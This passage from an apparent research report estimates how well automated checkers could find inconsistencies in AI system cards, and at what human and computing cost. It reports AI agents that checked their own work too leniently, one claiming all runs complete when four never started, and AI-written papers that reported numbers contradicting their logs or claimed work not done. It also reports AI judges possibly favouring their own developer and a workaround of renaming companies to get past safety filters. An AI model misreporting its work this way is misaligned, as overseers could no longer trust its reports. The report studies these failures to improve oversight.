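| Rules on related topics, with proof (VeriSpec) | 13 | 5 | $55.62 |

When the model was given the whole Model Spec, it often found an apparent conflict but missed a nearby exception that resolved it. When the rules were grouped by section, it missed contradictions between distant parts of the document. VeriSpec divided the 405 rules into 32 groups by topic and authority, since the Model Spec already settles conflicts between rules of different authority. System cards also repeat statements in distant sections, so the checker should receive their passages grouped by topic, such as everything about one test or one type of risk.

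Xie and colleagues require the model's "proof" to describe a situation in which both rules apply, explain why no response could satisfy both, and show that nothing in the surrounding text resolves the conflict. This requirement cut the flags from 221 to 13 and raised confirmed contradictions from three to five. For a system card, the checker would have to quote both passages, show that they concern the same model, snapshot, test and settings, and explain why no note accounts for the difference.

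VeriSpec's precision of 38.5% is a rough estimate because it is based on only 13 flags. Contradictions between rules may also be harder to judge than contradictions between results. The comparison between methods is more informative because every method used the same document and the same model.

Detailed instructions also help. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* tests Claude Code, an AI agent that can run programs, on astrophysics papers with planted errors. The agent found 28.8% of the errors when given a one-sentence request for a referee report, and 61.0% when given full instructions on what to check. It wrote 21 longer Python scripts to test numbers with the full instructions and none with the short request. But even with full instructions, it never retrieved the papers cited in the manuscripts, although it had access to them. A screen should therefore run the essential checks itself rather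 than let the agent decide whether to run them.

A second model then tries to refute each flag. It should come from a different developer than the first, because models from one family tend to miss the same things, as Maier notes in the account of the 936 AI agents. It should also be required to quote the passage that explains the mismatch, since otherwise it could dismiss almost any mismatch by supposing that the developer had used different settings. The note on page 212 is a good reason to reject the pairing of 71.2% with 74.6%, but no passage in the card explains the 72.1%.

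Maier also reports that, in a journal run by the agents, reviewers that read only the text caught the flaw in 11 of 16 faulty drafts, but then raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, which disclosed the limitation. This step would have to avoid the same mistake, because system cards contain many such disclosures. When Anthropic writes that a score may be too high because some answers had leaked, a checker could flag the score even though the card already explains the problem.

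Safety filters can block parts of the screen. Xie and colleagues found that commercial models often refused to analyse the Model Spec until they replaced the names of the company and its models with invented ones. Claude Fable 5.1 still blocked most of their requests. System cards discuss cyberattacks and biological weapons at length, so a checker may refuse to read some of the most important sections. The screen should list any section the checker refuses as unread, so that nobody mistakes a lack of flags for a clean result.

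### Merging, ranking and handing over

One mistake can produce many flags. If the text, the summary and a plot all give 71.2%, a wrong number in a table conflicts with each of them. Repeated runs add duplicates, and VeriSpec's five runs produced 17 reports of 13 different contradictions. A program can group flags that share a claim, but a model or a person has to recognise when two differently worded complaints about a risk conclusion describe the same problem. The merged flag should record how many runs and methods found it, which may help the verifier decide where to start.

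The ranking should depend on what a reader would wrongly believe. Errors that change a safety conclusion, reverse the meaning of a plot or change the order of two models belong at the top. The caption that made Mythos Preview look like the most dishonest model would rank near the top, and a duplicate section number would come last. The size of a numerical difference is a poor guide to its rank. The 0.9 points in the Heron 2 example change the order of two models, while a much larger mismatch in an appendix might not affect any reader's conclusion.

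The audit of machine-learning papers found that language models are unreliable at judging how important an error is, so the ranking should only set the order in which a person reads the flags. Hiding low-ranked flags could mean missing serious errors that the model had misjudged.

For Heron 2, the person who checks the flag would see:

- the sentence on page 5 and the table on page 214, with images of both pages
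- the model, snapshot, test and effort level for each score
- the calculation that makes 72.1% impossible in a single run of 500 tasks
- the second model's failed attempt to explain the difference

The verifier can then confirm the flag, reject it or mark it as undecidable from the card. The reason for each rejection is worth recording, because if several rejections have the same cause, such as a section-wide note on effort levels, the screen's operator can change the extraction step before the next card.

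### Machine-readable results

Much of this work reconstructs information that the developer probably had in structured form before writing the card. Mamirov and colleagues recommend that developers publish their documentation as JSON, a text format that programs can read directly, alongside the PDF. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) also recommends moving system cards towards machine-readable content, and it proposes standard identifiers for safety hazards so that people can track which ones a developer has fixed.

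Batzner and colleagues have built a shared format for evaluation results. Each record includes who ran the test, which model they used and how they accessed it, the settings, and how to interpret the score, including whether a higher number is better. That last detail would help catch a mislabelled honesty plot. An optional second file holds the model's individual answers. Converters produce these records automatically from three widely used test programs, and the public database covers more than 22,000 models.

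A record for Heron 2 could contain the following information:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Model | Heron 2, final snapshot |
| Run by | Developer |
| Test | RepoFix, all 500 tasks |
| Setting | High effort, one attempt per task |
| Measure | Share of tasks solved; higher is better |
| Result | 356 of 500 (71.2%) |

If software filled in both the summary and the table from this record, nobody could swap the digits in only one of them. If people still typed the numbers, a program could compare every copy with the record and immediately detect the error in the table, without having to guess the effort level or read values from a plot.

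The format alone does not guarantee a correct or complete record. Its automatic validation checks whether required fields are present and have the right type, so a wrong score can pass. Developers may also leave out the test settings. Reuel and colleagues examined 180 combinations of model and test for which both the developer and a third party had published results. The third parties' records contained 16.6% of the basic settings needed to repeat a test, and the developers' records contained none.

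Reuel and colleagues also use such records to find conflicting scores. Their software flags scores that differ by more than 5% between test setups or between organisations. It flagged 94 of 181 groups of results from several organisations. This helps people compare sources, but the threshold is too high for an error screen. It would miss every error that Anthropic corrected in its BrowseComp scores, because those corrections changed the scores by less than one percentage point. Within one card, two copies of the same result should agree exactly, apart from rounding.

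A structured database does not prevent errors in the prose around it either. The abstract of *Evaluation Cards* gives 101,843 results and 10 interviews, while the body gives 101,955 results and interviews with 12 people. The database may have grown while the researchers were writing, and both interview figures could be right if some interviews had more than one participant. A screen would flag both differences, but only the researchers could confirm whether either is a mistake.

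Linking each number to the file it came from would allow a stronger check. *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2026) argues that research agents should routinely record the links between claims and evidence. The 936 agents recorded these links for 1.92 million reported numbers. According to Maier, audits that recalculated the main findings from the saved files reproduced every claim they tested. An agent also turned 276 reviewer criticisms into scripts and ran them on the data. Of the 156 that reviewers had called major, 77 overturned the study's main conclusion. The other 79 did not, but the text alone had not been enough to show this.

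If such links led to the right runs, a developer's program could use them to find errors that checking the card against itself would miss, such as the wrong cheating rate in the original Claude 4 card. The program would not detect a test run with the wrong settings, because the saved results would contain the same mistake.

Numbers are also easier to link than conclusions. Maier reports that the agents were much less reliable at interpreting their results. Of the abstracts that reported no significant effect, 68% presented this as proof that none existed. A statement that alignment risk is "very low" depends on many tests and a judgement about how they fit together. No single output file contains it, so a screen would still have to find every passage that states the risk and compare them.

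## How many false alarms a screen would raise, and the hours needed to check them

No published study appears to measure how often a screen is right when it flags an inconsistency in a system card. Any figure for false alarms or checking time is therefore an estimate.

The closest measurement of false alarms comes from tests of model behaviour. In *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models*, Moshood, Bolante and colleagues (2026) tested whether the behaviour of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 matched safety claims in their cards. They produced 1,836 rewordings of 97 unsafe requests and sent every version to both models. Automatic classifiers flagged 312 cases in which a model appeared to refuse the original request but comply with a reworded one. People confirmed only 19 (6%). In the others, the rewording had removed the harmful intent or the model had not really complied.

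That 6% doesn't apply to an error screen, which compares parts of a document and sends nothing to the model, but it shows how false alarms can outnumber real failures when failures are rare. Because the 19 confirmed failures were only about 0.5% of the 3,672 tests, a false-positive rate of about 8% (293 false alarms) was enough to make 94% of the flags wrong.

### An estimate from claims and error rates

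Suppose a card contains N checkable claims, a share b of them are wrong, and the screen has recall r and false-positive rate f. Then:

true flags = N × b × r

false flags = N × (1 − b) × f

| Quantity | Assumed value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Checkable claims (N) | 2,000 | About six per page in a 319-page card |
| Wrong claims | 10, so b = 0.5% | Three to five known in one card, plus some that nobody has noticed |
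| Recall (r) | 80% | Between 60% and 99% in two tests with planted errors |
| False-positive rate (f) | 0.5% or 0.1% | No test large enough to confirm either |
| Time per flag | 15 minutes | No measurement available |

If f is 0.5%, the screen raises 2,000 × 0.005 × 0.8 = 8 true flags and 2,000 × 0.995 × 0.005 ≈ 10 false ones. Checking all 18 takes about 4.5 hours. If f is 0.1%, the screen still raises 8 true flags but only about 2 false ones, and checking them takes 2.5 hours.

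The figure of 2,000 claims is a rough estimate. The Claude 4 card's table of cheating rates has six percentages for each of three models, and with two factors in the caption and two averages in the section's opening, that short passage has 22 numbers. Most of a card is less dense. If the 56 pages on capabilities in the card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 average 15 checkable claims each, and the other 263 pages average four, the total is about 1,900. A stricter definition of a checkable claim would give far fewer. Moshood and colleagues found only 56 safety claims in the two cards they studied, though they covered just three subjects, including self-harm.

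Older cards were much easier to check. According to Workroom Productions' *How do LLM Makers Assess their Models?* (2026), the June 2024 card for Claude 3.5 had six pages of assessment. At six claims a page, a screen with a false-positive rate of 0.5% would raise a false alarm on about one in five such cards.

The number of errors is even less certain. Litvak notes that nobody knows the true distribution of errors in scientific papers, and the same is true of system cards. Litvak considers estimating it by dividing the number of errors found of each type by the share of that type that checkers usually catch. If a screen with 80% recall found eight errors in a card, the estimate would be about ten. This method fails for any type of error that no checker can find.

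The number of false flags hardly depends on how many errors a card contains. At f = 0.5%, a card with no errors would still produce 10 false flags, which would take 2.5 hours to check. Precision would be about 7% if the card had one error and about 77% if it had 40.

### Whether such a low false-positive rate is realistic

*MedPhysBench* (Nusrat, 2026) tested 12 language models on the calculations medical physicists use for tasks such as setting radiation doses. In the checking tasks, a model had to decide whether a colleague's calculation was right, given either the full worksheet or only the final result. Half of the items contained one planted error. The five best models caught at least 96.7% of the errors and raised false alarms on 0% to 4% of the correct items.

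GPT-6.1 Sol raised no false alarms on 150 correct results. With so few items, the 95% confidence interval reaches 2.4%, so this doesn't establish that its false-alarm rate is below 0.5%. To bring the upper limit down to 0.5%, a checker would have to judge about 740 correct items without a false alarm, or about 3,700 for a limit of 0.1%. The table shows how much this uncertainty matters for a card with 2,000 claims and ten errors.

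| False-positive rate | True flags | False flags | Precision | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8 | 2 | 80% | 2.5 hours |
| 0.5% | 8 | 10 | 45% | 4.5 hours |
| 2.4% (upper limit for GPT-6.1 Sol) | 8 | 48 | 14% | 14 hours |
| 4% (Claude Opus 5.5, shown only results) | 8 | 80 | 9% | 22 hours |

A screen could do better than the lower rows because fixed rules can handle many of the claims. Ozaki (2026), in *Benchmarking locally hosted language models for journal editorial work*, planted 40 violations of a journal's guidelines in a manuscript. A program with no language model found 31 of them in under a tenth of a second and raised no false alarms on a corrected copy. The best language model found 36, with one false alarm, and took 12 minutes. Together they found all 40. The program caught a table numbered out of order, which the language models missed in all 62 runs.

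Ozaki used one invented manuscript and models small enough to run on a desktop workstation, so the exact numbers may not apply elsewhere. Still, if rules with almost no false alarms covered three quarters of a card's 2,000 claims, an LLM checker with a 2% false-alarm rate would raise about 10 false flags on the remaining 500, for an overall rate of 0.5%.

Context also reduces false alarms. In Nusrat's tests, the small open model gpt-oss-20b wrongly rejected 5% of correct calculations when it saw the worksheet and 39% when it saw only the result. A checker that receives two numbers from a card, without notes on how the developer obtained them, is in a similar position to the model that saw only the result.

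### An estimate from flags per page

Another way to estimate the work is to take the number of flags a checker raises on papers and scale it by length. The checker that Bianchi and colleagues ran on machine-learning papers raised 4.66 flags per paper. They don't report the average length, but if it was 20 pages with appendices, a 319-page card would get about 74 flags at the same rate. At the checker's precision of 83.2%, about 62 of those would be correct and 12 would be false alarms.

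*Auditing AI peer reviewers* reports the number of flags and pages for unaltered papers. One of its systems, SKEPTHICAL, has separate modules for citations, mathematics, numbers and general issues, and raised 106 flags on 15 astrophysics papers with a median length of 13 pages. GPT-5.5, given a one-sentence prompt asking for a referee report, raised 131 flags on 15 machine-learning papers with a median length of nine pages. Detailed instructions cut this to 69.

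| Flags counted | Flags per page | Flags on a 319-page card | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bianchi and colleagues, only tables, figures and cross-references | 0.03 | 11 | 3 hours |
| Bianchi and colleagues, all | 0.23 | 74 | 19 hours |
| GPT-5.5, detailed instructions | 0.51 | 163 | 41 hours |
| SKEPTHICAL, astrophysics | 0.54 | 173 | 43 hours |
| GPT-5.5, one-sentence prompt | 0.97 | 310 | 77 hours |

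These totals range from slightly below the first estimate to 17 times as high. Most of the gap comes from true flags. The first estimate assumes ten errors in a card, while the second uses the error rate of research papers. Over half of Bianchi and colleagues' flags on those papers concern formulas and proofs. The numbers of false flags are similar, at 10 in the first estimate and 12 when all of Bianchi and colleagues' flags are scaled up. Counting only flags on tables, figures and cross-references gives about nine true flags and two false ones, almost the same as the first estimate with f at 0.1%. This agreement is partly luck, because it depends on the assumed length of 20 pages and on applying the overall precision to two categories.

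The higher totals come from systems that write referee reports. Many of their flags are criticisms of method or presentation, which an error screen would not ask for. The benchmark's false-positive rates, mostly below 10%, also understate the false alarms a person checking a card would face. They are the share of flags judged clearly false, which is closer to one minus precision in the terms used here. A panel of language models made many of those judgements and put some flags in a separate "ambiguous" group, which a person would also have to spend time checking.

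Flags on mathematics were the least reliable. The judges rejected 30% of them in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, compared with 3% of flags on general issues. System cards contain few equations, so screening them would avoid many of these false alarms.

The number of false alarms may not rise in proportion to a document's length. The benchmark excluded papers of more than 20 pages, and a model that reads 300 pages at once may report fewer problems per page. But a longer document also has more pairs of distant passages that can contradict each other.

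A small trial would be better than either estimate. At 18 flags per card, screening six cards would produce about 108 flags, which one person could check in 27 hours. Checking them would measure precision to within about 10 percentage points, and the person could also time each check.

### Minutes per flag, and who can settle it

None of the studies of error checkers reports a measured time for checking a flag, although several relied on people to do it. The 15-minute figure is an average over very different tasks.

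| Flag | Who can settle it | Assumed time |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong section number or total | Any careful reader | 2 to 5 minutes |
| Wrong label on a plot | A careful reader who understands the test | 10 to 20 minutes |
| Two scores for the same test | A reader can confirm the mismatch, but only the developer can say which score is right | 10 to 20 minutes, plus the developer's time |
| Different risk levels in the summary and the body | Someone who knows that area of risk | 30 to 60 minutes |

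If a screen raised 18 flags on a card, and six took 4 minutes each to check, eight took 15 and four took 35, checking them all would take 284 minutes, or about 16 minutes per flag. At an average of 5 minutes per flag, the card would take 1.5 hours, and at 30 minutes it would take 9 hours.

Disputed scores are the hardest for an outsider to check. Reuel and colleagues found that only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs in their database, so there is usually no second measurement to compare. Outsiders often can't rerun the test either. According to Simula, several of the strongest results in the card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 depend on Anthropic's internal test software, large computing budgets or settings that the public interface does not offer.

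The developer may need only a few minutes to look up the number in its records. But an outsider can't make the developer check, and until it does, the cause of the confirmed mismatch remains unknown.

### A year of system cards

Anthropic published at least nine system cards between February and November 2026, from Opus 4.6 to Fable and Mythos 5.2. If five frontier developers each published ten a year, there would be 50 cards to screen. At 4.5 hours per card, checking the flags would take 225 hours, or nearly six weeks of full-time work. At 2.5 hours per card, it would take 125 hours. Both totals assume that every card is as long as the 319-page one, but most developers' cards are probably shorter. If each card produced 74 flags, the total would be about 930 hours, roughly half of one person's working year.

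Revised cards would add to this work, but by less than new cards would. *KAPPA* (2026) describes a system that checks proofs in statistics papers and, after a correction, rechecks only the results that the change affects. In three tests, rechecking cost 23% to 86% as much as the first check, depending on how much had changed. A screen could recheck revised cards the same way and keep the human verdicts on unchanged passages.

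*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* counted 1.25 million model cards on Hugging Face. Most are short, but together they are a far larger problem. If each had ten checkable claims and the rates were the same as for a system card, a screen would raise only 0.09 flags per card. Over the whole collection, that would still be about 112,000 flags, 62,000 of them false. Checking all the flags would take 28,000 hours, or more than 15 years for one person working full time.

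Screening a random sample of 1,000 cards would produce about 90 flags, which would take about 22 hours to check, and would be enough for a rough idea of how common errors are. A platform could also reduce the work by screening only the cards of its most downloaded models, or by sending each flag to the card's author, who can settle it faster than an outside reviewer.

### Computing cost and human cost

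In Nusrat's test, the five best checkers cost from about half a cent per item (GPT-6.1 Sol) to almost four cents (Claude Fable 5.1). At those prices, one pass over 2,000 claims would cost between $9 and $74. Bianchi and colleagues paid less than 50 cents per paper, so a card 16 times as long would cost less than $8. The table uses Nusrat's prices and assumes that a verifier costs $60 an hour.

| | One system card | 50 system cards | 1.25 million Hugging Face cards |
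|---|---|---|---|
| Checking time | 4.5 hours | 225 hours | 28,000 hours |
| Human cost | $270 | $13,500 | $1.7 million |
| Computing cost, one pass | $9 to $74 | $450 to $3,700 | $57,000 to $460,000 |

Having people check the flags costs about four to thirty times as much as a single screening pass. This fits the shortage of experts that heise online reported at the Black Spatula Project. The price of computing is also falling quickly, as Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott found with their benchmark, but experts' hourly rates are not.

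Computing costs are not always negligible, however. Five passes with the most expensive model would cost about $370, more than paying the person who checks the flags. Each false flag costs $15 in verifier time, so an extra $40 pass saves $80 overall if it removes eight false flags, but costs $160 in total if it adds eight and finds nothing new.

### Filters, rankings and caps

A second pass can remove false flags, but it will also remove some true ones. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) studies this trade-off for AI-written solutions to hard problems, where most of the solutions are wrong. Its method limits the share of valid solutions it may reject, then removes as many invalid ones as possible. One step proposes a specific error and another tests whether it is real, since confirming a named error can be easier than finding one. At the same low limit, this left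 people with 46% fewer invalid solutions to review than voting-based methods did.

In an error screen, flags take the place of the solutions. If the 46% carried over, the 10 false flags on a card would fall to about five. A stronger filter might remove 80% of the false flags, along with 10% of the true ones. The table compares filtering with a cap on how many flags a person has to read. Every row starts from the estimate with f at 0.5%.

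| Method | True flags | False flags | Recall | Precision | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check everything | 8 | 10 | 80% | 45% | 4.5 hours |
| Filter | 7.2 | 2 | 72% | 78% | 2.3 hours |
| Cap of ten, random order | 4.5 | 5.5 | 45% | 45% | 2.5 hours |
| Cap of ten, perfect ranking | 8 | 2 | 80% | 80% | 2.5 hours |

A cap makes the workload predictable, but its effect on recall depends on how the flags are ranked. With a random order, it loses almost half of the true flags. Language models' confidence scores are still poorly calibrated, so a real ranking would fall between the last two rows. Capping only the LLM checker's flags would lose fewer true flags, because flags from fixed rules are fewer, more reliable and quicker to check.

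Changing the prompt can also make a checker find more errors but raise more false alarms. One of the models Ozaki tested found 26 of the 40 violations when it received all the guidelines at once, and raised no false alarms on the corrected manuscript. When it checked one area of the guidelines at a time, it found 32 and raised one false alarm. Finding six more errors is worth one false alarm on a short manuscript, but a card has many more correct passages that a checker could wrongly flag.

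### Thresholds for private queries and public accusations

How certain someone should be before acting on a flag depends on the cost of being wrong. Let p be the probability that a flag is right, B the benefit of reporting a real error and H the harm of reporting a false one. Reporting is worthwhile on average if p × B is greater than (1 − p) × H, which means:

p > H / (B + H)

A false flag in a private query takes the developer a few minutes to check. If correcting a real error is worth four times as much as that time, the minimum precision is 1 / (4 + 1) = 20%. Even the unfiltered list, with a precision of 45%, would meet it, so a developer that screens its own draft could reasonably accept such a list. An outsider should aim higher, perhaps at 80%, because a developer that receives mostly false alarms will stop reading them.

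A query should also ask about the mismatch without proposing a correction. In Nusrat's tests, Claude Sonnet 5.5 raised 16 false alarms when it was given only the results, and each time it suggested replacing a correct number with a wrong one.

A false public accusation can damage a developer's reputation and mislead readers about a model's safety, and a later retraction may not reach everyone who saw it. If that harm is 19 times the benefit of publishing a real error, a flag should be published unchecked only if the probability that it is correct is above 19 / (1 + 19) = 95%. No filter in the estimates above comes close to that, so a person would have to confirm every flag before publication.

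Even 95% precision may be too low for a routine programme. If the programme published eight errors for each of 50 cards a year, it would make 400 accusations, and about 20 would be false. At 99%, the level Dorothy Bishop wanted from statcheck, four would be false.

A careful reader can be almost sure that two pages give different scores for the same run, even without knowing which score is wrong. A public report that states only this disagreement can therefore meet the 99% standard without waiting for the developer's records, while a report that the developer overstated its model's score would need those records to meet it.

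## Who would run the screen, and what a consistent card can still hide

Who runs a screen partly determines what it can achieve, because operators differ in their access to the test results and their reasons for reporting errors.

| Operator | Strongest argument | Incentive problem | What happens to a confirmed flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer, before release | Can correct the error before anyone reads the card | Wants to launch on time and with good results | Staff fix the draft, and the public never hears of it |
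| Outside group, after release | Gains nothing from a flattering card and can treat all developers alike | Needs attention, which dramatic accusations attract | The group can publish the mismatch but can't force a correction |
| Auditor or regulator with the raw results | Can trace a number to the test run behind it | An auditor may depend on the developer for its fee; a regulator may lack staff | An auditor can withhold approval, and a regulator can act where the law allows |

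### The developer, before release

Screening a draft costs little, and false alarms do no public harm. The main difficulty is that the screen has to run again after the last edit, when staff have the least time to read flags.

Staff may also investigate a flag more thoroughly when the suspicious number makes the model look bad. It's unclear from Anthropic's changelogs whether this happens, since they include some errors that made a model look better and others that made it look worse. A written rule could reduce the risk by requiring staff to resolve every flag and record the reason. If the developer also published how many flags it had raised and confirmed, outsiders would learn something about errors that never reach a changelog.

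### Checking a card with the developer's own model

A developer will probably screen a card with its own model, which keeps the unreleased draft inside the company. A developer's model can find errors in the developer's own cards, as Claude Opus 4.6 did when a reader asked it to check the plots in the Mythos Preview card.

The greater danger may be that staff trust the model too much. In July 2026, critics objected to a launch chart for Claude Opus 5, and Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, thought the chart showed too much trust in Claude. Readers can't tell from the chart alone whether a model or a person checked it. It is unclear whether Anthropic responded.

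There is better evidence that AI agents are too lenient with their own work. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested nine AI agents on 15 open research problems. For each problem, an agent received a published paper with its code and data, and a follow-up idea from a scientist who had worked on it. The agent then ran experiments and wrote a new paper. The researchers inspected the records of 64 attempts and found overly lenient self-checking in 58.

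In one attempt, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four kinds of mathematical function at two settings, but its script launched them at only one. The model then wrote a program to check that every run was complete, and took the list of required runs from the same script. The program reported 41 of 41 runs complete, although four planned runs had never started. A card checker would miss omitted results in the same way if it took its list of expected results from the card. It would need the original test plan to detect them.

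A model might also favour its own developer. In *Into the Unknown*, GPT-6 Astra graded all the papers, including its own. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Opus 5.5 to regrade 30 of them. Claude passed 12 on research integrity, and GPT-6 Astra passed six. The table shows the average share of integrity criteria that each judge marked as failed.

| Developer of the agent | GPT-6 Astra as judge | Claude Opus 5.5 as judge | Difference in points |
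|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 3.5% | 1.3% | −2.2 |
| Anthropic | 16.7% | 8.1% | −8.6 |
| Others, with freely available weights | 27.6% | 23.9% | −3.8 |

Claude was most lenient towards Anthropic's agents in percentage points, but the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. In relative terms, it was more lenient towards OpenAI's agents, whose failure rate fell by almost two thirds, compared with about half for Anthropic's. The two judges also ran in different software. The result is therefore weak evidence of favouritism, but it shows that a pass rate can double when the judge changes.

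### Whether another developer's model finds different errors

In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by a Claude model. The same model reviewed them in a new session, and so did models from other developers. Of the errors that Claude or GPT-5.4 found, both found 41.2%. Two Claude sessions overlapped more, at 52.2%.

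One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the errors (about 85 of the 150), while two reviews by Claude found 42.7% (about 64). However, the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so part of the gain may have come from adding a better reviewer. A small, cheap model from another developer did no better than Claude reviewing its own work.

Different models still share many mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Sharing a developer raised this agreement by only about two percentage points on that leaderboard and about seven on a second one. More accurate models also agreed more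 often on wrong answers, even when they came from different developers.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with specialised decision models and reports a similar pattern for grading. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors.

Using a second developer's model is worthwhile, but its agreement with the first is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose two checkers each miss 20% of the errors. If their misses were independent, 4% of the errors would get past both, but if they always missed the same errors, 20% would. For system cards, the share would probably be somewhere in between. Planting errors in a draft card and running both checkers would give a direct estimate of it.

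### An outside group, after release

An outside group can apply one method to every developer's cards and compare each card with earlier ones. A developer could do this too, but readers would have less reason to trust its findings about competitors.

The group might introduce bias by screening a company it dislikes more often, or by publishing only the results that get attention. Announcing in advance which cards it will screen, and reporting the ones without confirmed errors too, would make selective reporting harder. Psychologists' anger at the public posting of statcheck results is a good reason to contact the developer before publishing results.

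That contact needs a deadline, because a developer can ignore a private message. After the deadline, the group could publish the mismatch. Even if the developer still doesn't reply, readers will know not to rely on either number. If the developer corrects the card, the group should screen the new version and check that the changelog mentions the change.

### What a consistent card can still hide

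A card can leave out a test without contradicting itself. In the talk *Hidden Pitfalls of AI Scientist Agents*, Kasirzadeh (2025) described testing two open-source systems that carry out research automatically. The systems chose easier benchmarks, let test data leak into training, misused metrics and selected favourable results afterwards. Nobody has shown that developers' evaluation teams do the same, but all four practices could produce a report in which every number matches.

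Reporting only the best of several results can raise a model's score without anyone changing a number. Suppose ten snapshots of a model are equally good, with a true score of 70%, and their measured scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of one point. The best of the ten will score about 71.5% on average. If the developer reports only that result and copies it correctly everywhere, a screen will find no error to flag.

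A program could compare the tests listed in a card with those in the previous card and flag any that are missing. This would catch a test that the developer dropped, but not one that the developer ran and never reported.

A consistent card can also hide favourable test settings. Maier (2026), in *Both Columns, One Vendor*, examined the launch page for Claude Opus 5.5, which compares the model with Opus 5 on nine benchmarks. On one test of scientific work, Opus 5 scores 29.0% and Opus 5.5 scores 58.7%. Anthropic states that it tested at maximum effort but, according to Maier, does not give the effort level for the Opus 5 column. The new model may be much better, or Opus 5 may have run under less favourable conditions. The statement about maximum effort may also cover both models. A screen could list the effort level as missing, but the omission doesn't contradict anything on the page.

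A wrong number that the developer copies correctly throughout the card is the hardest error to find. *Into the Unknown* shows how often a finished paper can differ from the work behind it. GPT-6 Astra, as the judge, compared all 135 papers with their code and logs, and 114 failed the integrity check. Ninety did not match their code, 85 reported numbers that contradicted the records, and 68 claimed work that the agent had not completed. Some papers had more than one of these faults.

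The six weakest agents failed on every paper, while GPT-6 Astra passed on 11 of 15. Favouritism probably doesn't explain all of its lead, because GPT-6 Astra's numbers were also among the easiest to trace with a program that doesn't use a language model.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues checked by hand where 256 of the papers' numbers came from. After excluding those that were not results, they found 53 without proper support. Only six were missing from the agent's files, and the other 47 were real values that the agent had reported as something else.

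| What the paper reported | What the number actually was |
|---|---|
| The error of the proposed method | A standard deviation from another experiment |
| The accuracy of a quantum simulation with the new method | The accuracy of the older method used for comparison |
| An average over three runs | The result of a single run |
| How many times more operations a quantum circuit needed | A time in seconds |

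After adjusting for how they chose the sample, the researchers estimated that about 81% of the unsupported numbers were of this kind. If an agent used such a number in both the abstract and the results, comparing the two would find no mismatch. These papers are not system cards, and a developer's staff may be more careful. But system cards can also contain false numbers that match their captions, as the wrong cheating rate in the original Claude 4 card did.

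*Into the Unknown* does not measure how many failures a reader of the paper alone would have missed. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing this. In that study, three AI agents wrote 117 computer science papers. An AI reviewer that saw only the manuscripts gave Claude Code's papers an average of 5.45 out of 10, while human submissions to a leading machine-learning conference averaged 5.42.

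Other AI reviewers then assessed the same papers with access to the code and logs. The average score fell by 0.85 points for Claude Code's papers and 0.42 for those by OpenAI's Codex. Some of the drop may come from the change of reviewers. More direct evidence comes from the researchers' own inspection, in which they found results that did not match the output files in 5% of Codex's papers, 31% of Claude Code's and 77% of Kimi Code's. All three agents used models from before the summer of 2026, so current rates may be lower.

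Text in a document can also mislead an AI reviewer, as Ananya (2026) reports in *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool*.

### An auditor or regulator with the raw results

An auditor who has the output files can check whether a reported number came from the right test run. Searching the files for the number is not enough. In the study by Alfaqeeh and colleagues, such a search accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported numbers because the same values appeared elsewhere.

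Their program therefore also looks at the context. It first finds every entry in the result files that rounds to the reported number. It then compares the words around the number in the paper with the labels of each entry. Finally, it repeats the comparison for ten slightly different numbers, to see whether the match could be a coincidence. One paper reported a result of 0.1000, which appeared 24 times in the agent's files. The best match was a configuration setting, so the program did not accept it.

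The program accepted 85 of the hand-checked numbers, and people agreed on 78 of them (92%). But in a separate set of papers, it could confirm only about 23% of the results, and most of the rest were correct. At that rate, it would confirm about 460 numbers in a card with 2,000 and leave about 1,540 for other methods.

Checking a random sample of the remaining numbers would find few errors if errors are rare. At an error rate of 0.5%, a sample of 60 numbers has about a 26% chance of including at least one error. An auditor would do better to trace every number that supports a conclusion about serious risk and then sample the others.

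Checking only the most prominent numbers can miss unsupported ones elsewhere in a paper. GPT-6 Astra gave Claude Opus 5.5's papers good marks for integrity after checking a few central values in each. The tracing program could confirm only 14% of the numbers in Opus 5.5's papers, compared with 76% in GPT-6 Astra's. Some of the unconfirmed numbers in Opus 5.5's papers were correct, and others appeared in no file. Estimating how common each case was would require a larger hand-checked sample.

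The auditor would also have to inspect the test software or repeat the test to find a misconfigured run, like the one behind OpenAI's health scores for GPT-6 Astra.

An auditor whom the developer chooses and pays may also hesitate to report embarrassing errors, since the developer can hire someone else next year. A regulator doesn't have this conflict, but it needs legal authority to see the results and staff who understand the tests. Either may have to keep its findings confidential, and then the public learns little from a confirmed error unless the developer must correct the card or the auditor is allowed to publish a summary.

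### Legal duties on accuracy

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a report when they release a new frontier model. The report must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and the role of outside evaluators. A developer can put this information in its system card.

The law also prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. Large developers also may not make such statements about whether they follow their own published safety frameworks. The law exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer.

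Most errors that a screen finds would fall outside this prohibition. A wrong coding score is usually not a statement about catastrophic risk, and an honest typing error would probably qualify for the exception. A wrong statement about biological weapons could violate the prohibition, especially if the developer had confirmed the flagged error and left it in place. SB 53 does not require an outside audit or a consistency check.

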